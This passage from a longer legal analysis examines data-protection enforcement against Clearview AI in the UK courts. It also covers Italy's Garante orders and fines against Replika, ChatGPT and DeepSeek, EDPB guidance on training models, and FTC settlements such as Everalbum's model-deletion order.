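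The step is a request to prosecutors, who decide whether to investigate and whether to charge anyone, although PPC Land, a marketing trade site, described it as criminal charges. Prosecutors would have to prove more than a breach of the GDPR, because Section 63 requires an intention to make an unlawful gain or cause harm and protects only data that the person has a legitimate interest in keeping secret. Clearview's lawyers could argue that nobody has such an interest in a picture on a public page. The Austrian data protection authority rejected the company's use of such pictures in 2023, but a criminal court would have to consider the argument afresh, under a stricter standard of proof.

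## Clearview AI in the British courts

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has challenged its fine in court. The ICO lost in the first court in 2023 and won in the second in 2025, and a third court heard the case in October 2026. All three courts considered only whether the ICO had the power to act against the company.

### The notices of May 2022

The ICO investigated Clearview jointly with Australia's privacy regulator, according to Castro-Edwards in *Clearview AI Inc wins appeal against £7.5m Information Commissioner’s Office fine*. On 18 May 2022 the ICO served two notices on the company. One imposed a fine of £7,552,800 (about €9 million), less than half the amount that Italy, Greece and France each fined it. The other ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data from the public internet and to delete what it already had.

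The ICO found breaches of most of the articles that the EU authorities cited. It also found that Clearview had breached the rights to object and to be free of certain automated decisions, and had not carried out an impact assessment. According to SCL's *First-Tier Tribunal overturns fine of £7.5 million by ICO on Clearview AI*, the ICO found that Clearview had no process to stop it keeping data indefinitely, and that it asked people who enquired about their data for more information, including photos, which may have discouraged them from objecting.

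Clearview's business in Britain had ended by the time the ICO served the notices. A small number of British clients had tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020 and made 721 searches. The company now had no British office, and its clients were in the United States and other countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Panama. In June 2022 Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's notices. The company disputed both the breaches and the ICO's jurisdiction, and the tribunal considered jurisdiction first.

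Jurisdiction depended on two questions. The first was territorial scope, meaning which foreign companies the law reaches. As in Hamburg, this depended on whether Clearview's processing was "related to" monitoring people's behaviour under Article 3. This was hard to settle because Clearview's clients do the searching. The second was material scope, meaning which activities the law covers. Article 2 excludes using data for activities outside the "scope of Union law", and Clearview served foreign police forces and security agencies, which British and EU regulators cannot control. The UK GDPR is worded slightly differently, but the judges treated it as equivalent to the EU GDPR on both questions.

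### The First-tier Tribunal's ruling for Clearview

The First-tier Tribunal heard the case over three days in November 2022 and ruled on 17 October 2023. The GDPR does not define "behaviour" or "monitoring", so the tribunal had to interpret both terms. It reasoned that a description of behaviour includes a verb, so where a person is, what they are doing and who they associate with count as behaviour, but their height, age and name do not.

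To decide what counts as monitoring, the tribunal relied on Recital 24, which refers to whether people "are tracked on the internet" and to the later use of profiling techniques. It concluded that a single search can be monitoring, because tracking someone can mean finding out where they are at one moment. Putting a name to a face would not be monitoring, but a police officer who uses the results to predict where a suspect will be, and arrests them there, has monitored that person.

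On this view, only Clearview's clients monitored people, because Clearview's software sorts templates by facial similarity, which reveals nothing about what anyone does. But the clients could not have monitored anyone in this way without the database, which had no other purpose. Clearview's processing was therefore related to monitoring, and the company lost on territorial scope.

Clearview won on material scope. Its general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, had testified that every current client carried out law enforcement or national security functions, and the ICO had not challenged him. The tribunal accepted this and concluded that Clearview's own processing also fell outside data protection law, without explaining why a private supplier should share its clients' position. Clearview's lawyers had based their case on territorial scope, and neither side had argued material scope in depth.

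The ruling cancelled the fine and the deletion order. A First-tier decision does not bind later panels, but if others had followed this one, any foreign company that sold only to police and security agencies could have collected data on people in Britain without having to follow the UK GDPR. The ICO sought permission to appeal and received it in January 2025. Mulcaire called the appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

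### Whether serving foreign police exempts a private company

The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal on points of law, upheld three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). Three judges sat because the questions were unusually difficult. Privacy International, one of the groups behind the complaints of May 2021, intervened.

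Two of the successful grounds concerned material scope. The ICO argued in Ground 1 that the First-tier Tribunal was wrong to find that Clearview's clients fell outside the law's scope, and in Ground 2 that it was wrong to find the same of Clearview itself. Both grounds depended on the exclusion in Article 2, and the judges heard three interpretations of it.

The ICO thought the exclusion covered everything beyond the EU's competence, including the acts of foreign states. Privacy International thought it covered only matters that member states had kept for themselves, such as their own national security. It argued that foreign states needed no exclusion because international law already protects them. Clearview's counsel, Anya Proops, argued that the exclusion must protect private companies too, since it would otherwise achieve nothing. She said that when a police officer uploads a picture,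 Clearview's work merges with the officer's, so regulating Clearview would mean indirectly regulating a foreign state.

The judges adopted Privacy International's reading. They were bound by the Schrems II ruling because the CJEU gave it while EU law still applied in Britain. That ruling read the exclusions in Article 2 strictly and held that Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland to the United States stayed within the GDPR even if American security agencies might later use the data. A later CJEU ruling, on Latvian drivers' penalty points, was only persuasive for a British tribunal but supported the same reading. Both Proops and Privacy International's counsel had compared EU law to the rules of a members' club. The judges used the comparison too, and thought it would be strange for a club's rules to include a clause about people who had never joined.

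They rejected the claim that Clearview's work merges with its clients'. The client uploads a picture, Clearview searches its database, and the client receives the results. Each has a separate task, as in any other exchange of data. The argument also left out Clearview's work collecting and sorting billions of pictures before a client uploads anything.

The judges still had to check whether international law protected Clearview independently of Article 2. A state's immunity can extend to its agents. In an earlier English case, a Canadian bank had shared the immunity of Mongolia's central bank, for which it held gold. But Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent. It could hardly have done so, because it stressed when arguing about territorial scope that it was independent of its clients and did not know what they did with the results. The judges knew of no authority that gave immunity to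 an independent commercial supplier, and Ground 2 succeeded.

Ground 1 succeeded on narrower facts. Everyone agreed that the ICO cannot regulate foreign governments, but some of Clearview's clients were private contractors. Clearview had to prove that these contractors exercised a state's sovereign authority, and the statement that they carried out law enforcement functions was too general.

The ICO also warned that if Clearview served British police, separate rules on law enforcement data would cover the police, but no rules would cover Clearview. The judges did not need to decide this point. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* calls such a gap untenable and treats the case as a warning about national security exemptions in laws aimed at private companies. The warning is reasonable, since governments increasingly buy surveillance as a service.

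### What counts as monitoring behaviour

In Ground 3, the ICO argued that Clearview itself monitors people, regardless of what its clients do. The Upper Tribunal agreed, and this finding is the most far-reaching part of its decision.

The ICO's counsel argued that a hotel with a camera in its lobby monitors its guests as soon as the camera records them, even if nobody ever watches the recording, because the hotel makes it so that someone can watch it if necessary. The judges accepted this and applied it to Clearview. They held that monitoring can consist of automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for later profiling, including by another organisation, even if no human looks at the data.

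Clearview objected that it does not sort its pictures by behaviour. The judges replied that someone who wants to monitor people files information by identity, which Clearview's templates make possible. The First-tier Tribunal had seen the file of one man who, according to a caption, was in Memphis. It contained pictures of him smoking, carrying a handgun, performing a particular song and appearing with the same child over time, as well as more than one police mugshot. Clearview would have held all this in searchable form even if no client had ever looked for him.

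The hotel comparison is imperfect. A hotel chooses what its camera records, whereas Clearview collects pictures taken by other people and may hold only one uninformative portrait of a given person. Calling that monitoring of the person's behaviour stretches the meaning of "monitoring". The judges in effect answered this by assessing the system as a whole, which searches the internet almost constantly and adds new pictures of the same people as it finds them.

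The judges also upheld the First-tier Tribunal's narrower reasoning as an alternative. Even if Clearview did not monitor anyone, its processing would still relate to monitoring by its clients, and Article 3 does not require the same company to do both. Proops conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of the words. She relied instead on the principle that a law should reach abroad as little as its wording allows. The judges answered that the legislators had expressly given Article 3 effect abroad, so there was no reason to read it as narrowly as possible.

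The evidence about people in Britain was thinner. Clearview's database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that it must include British faces and that every search compares a picture with them. The tribunal also thought it more likely than not that foreign police had received results about people in Britain, although it had no documented case. The Upper Tribunal accepted this inference and added that Article 3 has no minimum threshold.

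Ground 4 failed. The ICO argued that the First-tier Tribunal should have considered the 721 trial searches, but the ICO had not mentioned them in its written or oral submissions on jurisdiction. This did the ICO little harm, because a ruling based on those searches would have covered only the months of the trial.

### What the ruling adds to the notices

The ICO's 2022 notices bound only Clearview. Another foreign company that built the same database could have contested the ICO's reading of Article 3 before a tribunal not bound by it. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes the Upper Tribunal's ruling as legally binding and a guide for future cases. First-tier Tribunal panels must now apply the ruling's interpretation unless a higher court overturns it.

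The appeal gave the ICO a binding rule that is broader than the one it applied in 2022. Its notices relied on the monitoring by Clearview's clients. The ICO developed the secondary argument that Clearview itself monitors people during the litigation, and Privacy International's reading of Article 2 prevailed.

Earlier EU decisions against Clearview had no visible influence on the judges. Privacy International filed the Greek, Austrian and Dutch decisions with its argument, but the judges did not rely on them because they would not admit new factual material on appeal. Hamburg's authority had argued in 2021 that Article 3 requires only a connection with monitoring, but nothing suggests that the judges knew of this argument. They did quote the EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope at length and found them helpful, following the Court of Appeal, which had called the guidelines relevant in an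 earlier case about online journalism.

The guidelines also limit the ruling. According to the EDPB, collecting personal data online does not automatically count as monitoring, and the controller's purpose matters. Some commentators read the decision more broadly. Legal IT Insider's *Clearview AI’s UK ruling* suggests that the law can now apply to an overseas company that uses UK residents' data commercially, even if it does not directly monitor UK customers. In *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), Ashfords regards the litigation as important for companies that train AI models on personal data. That importance is less certain, because a company that scrapes text to train a chatbot does not normally build a file on each person for later profiling, and that purpose was central to the ruling against Clearview.

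The ruling does not bind courts outside Britain, though they may find it persuasive. The judges interpreted the EU's GDPR as well as the UK version, because part of Clearview's processing took place before the end of 2020, when the EU regulation still applied in the UK. Their judgment is the first at this level on whether the EU text covers Clearview, and a court in Athens or Rome could cite it. The CJEU could also interpret the text differently, and the same words would then have different meanings in the UK and the EU.

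### The Court of Appeal

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The respondent is now called the Information Commission (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*).

Clearview has three grounds of appeal, according to Privacy International's written argument as reported in Rijo (2026), *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. It disputes that it monitors behaviour itself, that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and that the UK GDPR covers a service to foreign states. To win, it must succeed on the first ground and at least one of the other two, because a finding that Clearview itself monitors people would defeat the appeal regardless of who its clients are or what they do.

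Clearview maintains that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The second argument has some basis in how the database works. After a 2022 settlement in Illinois, Clearview blocked searches of photos whose location data placed them there and stopped making templates from new ones. It could do the same for Britain, but it estimated that only 2% of its images carried location data, so to remove everyone in Britain reliably it might have to delete far more than British pictures.

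The consequences of the order are still a weak argument about jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal held that proportionality bears on whether a penalty or order is justified, not on whether the ICO may act at all. Orders to stop in Italy, Greece and France have not visibly ended Clearview's business either, though the company seems to have ignored them.

Privacy International supports the ICO on both points about monitoring, and most of its 18-page submission concerns Clearview's foreign clients. The group argues that a private company cannot rely on its clients' immunity, and notes that Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities. The court had published no judgment by early December 2026.

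### The breaches nobody has tried

More than four years after the notices, no British tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law. The Upper Tribunal confirmed only that the ICO had the power to impose the fine. It did not reinstate the fine, contrary to a Biometric Update headline. It sent the rest of the appeal to a new First-tier panel, which must keep the earlier findings of fact, except the one about what Clearview's clients do.

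If Clearview loses in the Court of Appeal, the First-tier Tribunal will have to decide whether the company had a legal basis for collecting the photographs, whether any exception in Article 9 covered the templates, and whether the fine and the deletion order were proportionate. Clearview will bear the burden of proof, because the Court of Appeal ruled in a 2024 case about a pharmacy that whoever challenges an ICO penalty must show that it should not stand. Either side could then appeal on points of law. If Clearview wins, the fine and the deletion order will be overturned without any British judge having considered whether a company may build a face-recognition database from other people's photographs.

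## Replika and ChatGPT: Italy's first orders against chatbots

The GDPR's ban on biometric identification decided most of the face-recognition cases, but it is of little use against a chatbot. A chatbot's maker trains a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text, on vast amounts of writing that mentions real people, and then collects what users type. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority, usually called the Garante, stopped two chatbots within eight weeks, first Replika, a companion app from a small San Francisco company, and then ChatGPT.

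### A virtual friend with no age check

Replika gives users a "virtual friend" that they can set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. The app was free, but its maker, Luka Inc., earned about $2 million a month by selling extras such as voice chats, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. Press reports described tests in which the app gave minors unsuitable replies, and users complained in app-store reviews about sexual content.

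When the Garante then looked at the app itself, it found that new users gave only a name, an email address and their gender, and that the chatbot carried on even when someone said they were under age. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while Luka's terms barred only children under 13 and asked older minors to get a parent's permission. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the order that followed, also mentions Luka's promise to calm anxiety and improve users' mood. The Garante believed this increased the risk to emotionally fragile people.

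The Garante made two arguments about Luka's legal basis for processing personal data. First, Luka's privacy policy omitted essential points, so the Garante could not tell which of the GDPR's six legal bases the company relied on. Second, a contract could not be the basis for processing minors' data, because Italian law does not let minors enter contracts that involve handing over a substantial amount of personal data. The first argument is weaker, since a company can have a legal basis and explain it badly. The second is firmer, but it depends on Italian contract law and covers only minors. The Garante nevertheless stopped Luka from processing the data of every user in Italy, partly because the company had no way to tell children from adults.

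### How the Garante could act within days

The GDPR allows an authority to limit a company's use of data temporarily. The Garante's four-member panel normally makes such decisions, but an internal rule lets its president act alone when a case is too urgent to wait for a meeting. His measure lapses unless the panel ratifies it at the first available meeting, which must take place within thirty days.

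The president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the Replika order on 2 February 2023, and it took effect as soon as Luka received it. Ignoring it would have been a criminal offence. Once the order was in force, Luka had twenty days to explain itself. In the Skellefteå case, by contrast, the Swedish authority sent the school board questions first and decided six months later.

The Garante could also act alone because it knew of no Luka office in the EU. If a company has a lead authority, another authority that wants to intervene urgently must use Article 66 of the GDPR, which limits its measures to three months.

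The president used the same power against OpenAI on 30 March. Ten days earlier, a software error had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards, and 440 people in Italy were potentially affected, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The error prompted the inquiry, but none of the order's four grounds concerned it. The order was only two pages long (Clifford Chance, 2023), and the panel ratified it on 8 April.

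Il Foglio (2023) called the ChatGPT decision the first of its kind. The Replika order had already used the same procedure, though, and three of the four grounds were similar:

| | Replika, 2 February 2023 | ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unclear from the privacy policy; no contract possible with minors | None apparent for training the model on personal data |
| Information | Policy silent on essential points, especially minors' data | No adequate notice to users or to others whose data OpenAI had collected |
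| Age checks | None | None, although the terms set a minimum age of 13 |
| Accuracy | Not an issue in the order | Answers not always correct |

In both the Replika and ChatGPT cases, the Garante objected that minors could receive replies unsuited to their degree of development and self-awareness, a phrase that does not come from the GDPR. The shared wording is good evidence that officials worked from the Replika order when they turned to ChatGPT, as one would expect within a single authority.

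The most important objection to ChatGPT, however, was new. The order against Replika concerned people who had signed up for an app. OpenAI had trained its models on public web pages, so its use of data also affected people who had never opened ChatGPT, had no contract with OpenAI and had no reason to read its privacy policy. In the English press release that Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduces, the Garante said only that there "appears to be no legal basis" for the mass collection of data for training.

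### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, as IRIS Legal Observations reports. In *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* (2023), the jurist Vitalba Azzollini correctly pointed out that the order's wording limited data processing and did not shut down the service. But a chatbot cannot answer someone without processing what they type, so Il Foglio was right that Italians would, in practice, lose access.

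OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April and spoke to the panel by video two days later. On 11 April the panel agreed to suspend the order if the company met nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it trained its models, and let both object. It had to correct false information about people or, if that was technically impossible, delete their data. It also had to introduce an age gate, plan proper age verification and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

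The fifth condition has had the most consequences for other developers. The Garante required OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to choose either consent or legitimate interests instead. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, which allowed it to continue unless people objected, whereas consent would have meant asking each user in advance.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante allowed ChatGPT to return. Italy had required the new tools only for people in Italy, but OpenAI offered its objection and deletion form to users across Europe. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* lists the form among the company's commitments. The Garante had thus changed what people elsewhere in Europe could ask of OpenAI, without any other authority having to adopt its reasoning.

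OpenAI did not carry out every condition as written. The Garante had asked for an age gate that excluded anyone who declared an age under 18, but OpenAI admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed that a parent had agreed. It said it was still working on how to correct false statements. For the information campaign, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought advertisements without agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected strongly.

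Luka blocked Replika in Italy and asked the Garante to lift the order in March and again in April, but the Garante did not set its conditions until 22 June, 140 days after the order. OpenAI had waited 12 days. Luka's conditions included a better privacy notice, an age gate and a cooling-off period to stop a rejected child from trying another birth date. The conditions did not specify which legal basis Luka should use for training. The difference in waiting time may reflect how quickly each company approached the Garante, or the public pressure over ChatGPT, which had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy.

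### Two fines on narrower grounds

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign, and it announced the decision on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to it, had informed people poorly about training, had not checked users' ages and had not run an information campaign required earlier. The fifth violation concerned the legal basis for processing personal data.

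By then, the Garante's objection to OpenAI's legal basis was much narrower than in 2023. The GDPR requires a company to choose a legal basis before it starts processing data and to be able to prove that it did. ChatGPT became available on 30 November 2022, but OpenAI's first drafts of its impact assessment and legitimate interests assessment were dated 24 February 2023. The Garante concluded that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a basis in time. It did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training.

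OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and started using it. The Garante replied that whether a company offers a service depends on what the company does, and that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to Europeans from the first day by opening a free website to them. This reply is convincing for the period after the launch, but it does not settle whether the GDPR covered OpenAI's earlier collection of web pages in the United States, when the company offered Europeans no such service.

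The Garante sent the Irish authority, which became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, the questions of whether legitimate interests were a valid basis for training and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breached the principle of accuracy. These were two of the most important objections in the Garante's 2023 order, but it never ruled on either. Chiara (2025), a law journal report on the case, mistakenly lists accuracy among the breaches. The Garante found breaches that documents and dates could prove, as the Spanish authority later did with Aena's impact assessment.

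The Garante fined Luka €5 million in a decision dated 10 April 2025 and announced on 19 May. The fine was more than a fifth of a year's revenue at the 2023 rate. Luka had not submitted a defence to the formal charges. It had earlier claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority responsible, but gave no company name or address. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) rejects the claim for lack of evidence.

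The findings largely matched those of February 2023, according to *AI*, a notice on the EDPB's website. Luka had not said which legal basis applied to which use of data, and its policy, available only in English, did not mention one for developing its model. But the Garante dropped its charge about children's consent because Luka did not intend the service for minors. This was a significant retreat, since the 2023 order had relied heavily on what minors could not agree to, although the finding on age checks remained.

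Technical tests showed that Luka's new age gate was easy to get around. A child could sign up with a false birth date and later enter the real one without losing access. A rejected user could also try again in a private browser window with another email address.

The Garante did not decide whether Luka had trained its model lawfully. It opened a separate inquiry into that question, according to Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025). Luka challenged the fine in court.

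### The judgment of the Court of Rome

OpenAI also appealed in court on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision after considering only the first ground, that the Garante lacked competence (Tribunale di Roma (2026)).

When the Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, OpenAI, like Clearview, had no recognised establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. Three weeks later, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date and had to refer only continuing ones to Ireland.

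The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company acquires an EU establishment before the final decision. The Garante had read the opinion as limited to continuing breaches because it describes its questions as "mainly" concerning those, but the judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also thought it illogical to make competence depend on the kind of breach, since that is part of the merits. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

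The Garante's position let the authority that had investigated for a year finish its work, but it also split one case between two authorities. The judge's reading is clearer, but it gives a company under investigation an incentive to open an office in a country whose authority it prefers. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) discusses this concern. The 2019 opinion reduces the risk by requiring a real and lasting establishment, which Luka could not prove. The case against Luka is therefore less vulnerable to the argument that defeated the OpenAI fine, unless the company produces better evidence in court.

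PPC Land also cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts "one fine, zero survivors", which leaves out the fine on Luka. The Garante's reasoning on training, information and age checks can still persuade other authorities, but it now comes from a decision without legal effect. The emergency order of 2023 is in a better legal position because OpenAI did not ask the court to annul it and the judge accepted that the Garante had opened the later proceedings lawfully. However, the court did not test that order's reasoning either.

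### What the EDPB took from the Italian cases

On 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante set its conditions for OpenAI, the EDPB created a task force on ChatGPT so that national authorities could exchange information. Its announcement referred to the Italian action, making the task force one of the clearest cases of a first decision influencing what other authorities did next. The order influenced the EDPB's choice of subject more than its conclusions.

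The task force published its report on 24 May 2024. On accuracy, it partly supported the Garante. It accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to provide correct facts, but noted that users are likely to believe the answers. OpenAI should therefore explain how the model produces text and how unreliable it can be. Such a warning does not release the company from the accuracy principle, but the report did not say how much error the principle allows.

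The EDPB was more lenient than the Garante about what OpenAI had to tell people. The Garante had insisted that OpenAI inform non-users about the training and had ordered a media campaign. The task force thought that a company collecting data from millions of web pages might be exempt from informing each person individually, provided it met the conditions in Article 14. It required OpenAI to clearly inform users whose conversations it uses for training. The report had no separate chapter on age checks, which had been central to both Italian orders.

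The task force left the question of legitimate interests to the national investigations. It suggested that safeguards, such as excluding certain websites or removing personal data before training, could tip the balance in a company's favour. In December 2024 the EDPB answered more fully in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. It held that a company can rely on legitimate interests to develop and use AI models if it passes three tests. The company's interest must be lawful, specific and real. The company must need the personal data to pursue that interest, so it fails this test if less data or anonymous data would do. And the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest.

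This fits the Garante's fifth condition, which allowed legitimate interests as a legal basis in April 2023. The match is weak evidence of influence, because legitimate interests are one of the GDPR's six bases and the three tests come from earlier case law. The exclusion of contracts also had a common source in the EDPB's 2019 guidelines, which the Garante cited in its decision. Under those guidelines, a contract would generally not be a suitable basis for improving a service.

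The two bodies differed more on what people can expect. When the Garante set OpenAI's fine, it wrote that people who did not use ChatGPT had practically no expectation that OpenAI would train models on their data. If that were a general rule, it would be very hard for any model trained on the open web to pass the third test. The EDPB said authorities should assess expectations case by case, considering factors such as whether the data were public, where they came from and what relationship the person had with the company. A company can also improve its position with safeguards, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason. The EDPB's approach makes it possible to justify training on public data, but the EDPB did not approve OpenAI's training in particular.

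The opinion did not address sensitive data, such as information on health or sexuality. This is a large gap for an app like Replika, whose users may share such information with a virtual partner. The Garante had cited Article 9 in its first Replika order, but not among the breaches for which it fined Luka.

### DeepSeek and the objection to acting alone

On 30 January 2025 the Garante issued another urgent order, against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had reached millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy (2026)). As with Replika and ChatGPT, it objected to the privacy notice and the legal basis. It also objected to the storage of data in China and to the companies' reply that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. OpenAI had made a milder version of that argument about ChatGPT's first weeks. The Rome judgment would not help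 a company that still has no establishment in the EU. The Garante later used its urgent powers against a nudification app too.

Critics can fairly object that one authority, acting in haste, set the agenda for the whole EU. A two-page order with one signature took ChatGPT offline in Italy, and within two weeks every EU authority had joined a task force on the chatbot. The other authorities had not chosen the case, and the Garante never reached a final view on the order's boldest claim, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training. The annulment strengthens the objection, because Europe spent three years on a case that produced no binding ruling on the merits.

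The Garante has answered only a narrower, legal version of this objection. It maintains that OpenAI had no lead authority to wait for at the time. It also rejected OpenAI's defence that it had not foreseen ChatGPT's success, saying that a company must comply before it launches a service. The first argument is sound for March 2023, and even the Rome judge accepted that the Garante had jurisdiction at the outset. Waiting would also have had a drawback, since OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024 that people who did not use ChatGPT had been unable to opt out of training until the Garante intervened.

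## United States: settlements with small companies as a source of rules

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. Federal privacy statutes cover particular sectors, such as health records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and antitrust agency, covers much of the rest by enforcing Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company that breaks a promise in its privacy policy deceives its customers. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

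### How the FTC makes law without judgments

Five commissioners head the FTC, and no more than three may belong to the same party. When the staff think a company has broken the law, they draft a complaint and usually offer a settlement, called a consent order. The company can sign or contest the charges before a judge. If it signs, it neither admits nor denies the allegations, and it gives up its right to judicial review. The commissioners publish the agreement for thirty days of public comment and then vote on whether to make it final.

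A final FTC order binds only the company that signed it, often for twenty years. In early 2021, each violation of an order could bring a fine of up to $43,280, according to the FTC. A first offence usually brings no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for violating Section 5 itself.

A consent order legally resembles a contract and sets no precedent. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) argues that it nevertheless works like a precedent. The FTC had by then issued more than 170 privacy complaints, and only one had produced a judicial opinion. Companies and their lawyers studied the settlements instead. Chris Wolf, who ran the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells, read every order as soon as it came out. He told Solove and Hartzog that a company doing the same thing as the defendant could expect an investigation, and that some orders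 showed what the FTC regarded as best practice. Solove and Hartzog found that general standards had become specific enough over fifteen years to resemble rules. They call the result the functional equivalent of common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case.

Lawyers read the orders as if they were case law, but commissioners are freer to depart from them than a common-law court is to depart from precedent. A court has to follow higher courts' rulings or explain why a new case differs, whereas a majority of commissioners can abandon a predecessor's theory.

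### The objection to "regulation by enforcement"

Critics call this method regulation by enforcement. They say companies learn what the law requires only when the FTC accuses somebody of breaking it. Michael Scott, a legal scholar whom Solove and Hartzog quote, thought that the FTC's data security cases were "seemingly filed at random" and that the resulting orders gave other companies little guidance. No judge checks the FTC's reading of the law, since the company has waived review.

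The reasons companies settle make the second complaint more serious. A company that faces no fine has even less reason to go to court than Mercadona did, and courts defer to the FTC's interpretation of its own statute. These reasons matter most to a small company, which may not be able to pay for years of litigation even if its defence is good.

Solove and Hartzog reply that the FTC's standards developed predictably, and that it tends to choose cases in which the company has no viable defence. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told them that the staff would not bring a close case to the commissioners. This partly answers the complaint about notice, but it does not replace a judge, because the people who decide that a case is not close also bring it.

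Critics disagree about how to fix the FTC's common-law method. Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, and his adviser Jan Rybnicek wanted to replace it with formal guidelines, according to PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, though they were writing about unfair competition, not privacy. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* urges the FTC to move closer to a true common-law approach.

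The FTC can act more formally by issuing rules that define specific practices as unfair, as a federal appeals court explained in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018). A rule gives everyone notice, and the FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly breaks it, without first obtaining an order against that company. If the FTC wins a contested case, it may also seek penalties from others who knew of the decision and did the same thing, although they may still dispute that the practice is unfair. A settlement does not give the FTC that power, because it involves no adjudication.

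### Everalbum's photos and its models

Everalbum, a San Francisco company, ran Ever, an app that stored and sorted people's photos. About 12 million people had installed the app, but Everalbum was far smaller than Google or Facebook. In February 2017, Everalbum added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company turned on face recognition for every mobile user and gave them no way to turn it off.

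In May 2018, the month the GDPR began to apply, Everalbum started asking users in the EU, Illinois, Texas and Washington whether they wanted face recognition. It didn't ask other users until April 2019. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 people who answered turned the feature off. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra pointed out that the three states had passed laws on face recognition or biometric data. Those laws evidently influenced Everalbum more than two decades of FTC settlements had.

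The FTC made two charges against Everalbum. From July 2018, a page on its website implied that face recognition ran only if users turned it on, which was untrue for most of them. The company also told people that closing an account would delete their photos, but it kept them all until at least October 2019. About 36,000 users had closed their accounts since January 2017.

Meanwhile, Everalbum was developing its own face recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public collections to make four training datasets. It discarded the technology it built with the first two and submitted the technology it built with the third to a federal institute for accuracy tests. It used the technology it built with the fourth in its app and in products it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

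The settlement was announced in January 2021 and became final that May. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum ninety days to delete any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. It also had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and the face templates of users who had not expressly consented to them. Before using a customer's face for training again, it had to explain the purpose separately from its privacy policy and obtain express consent.

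A company that deletes only the photos it used to train a model keeps most of what it gained from them, because the trained model no longer needs them. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called this requirement a course correction. In 2019 the FTC had let Google and YouTube keep algorithms improved with illegally obtained data on children, and had let Facebook keep its face recognition technology. Both settlements passed 3–2. The same five commissioners voted unanimously for the Everalbum settlement. The three who had approved the 2019 settlements may have changed their minds, or they may have found it easier to take models from a small company than from Facebook.

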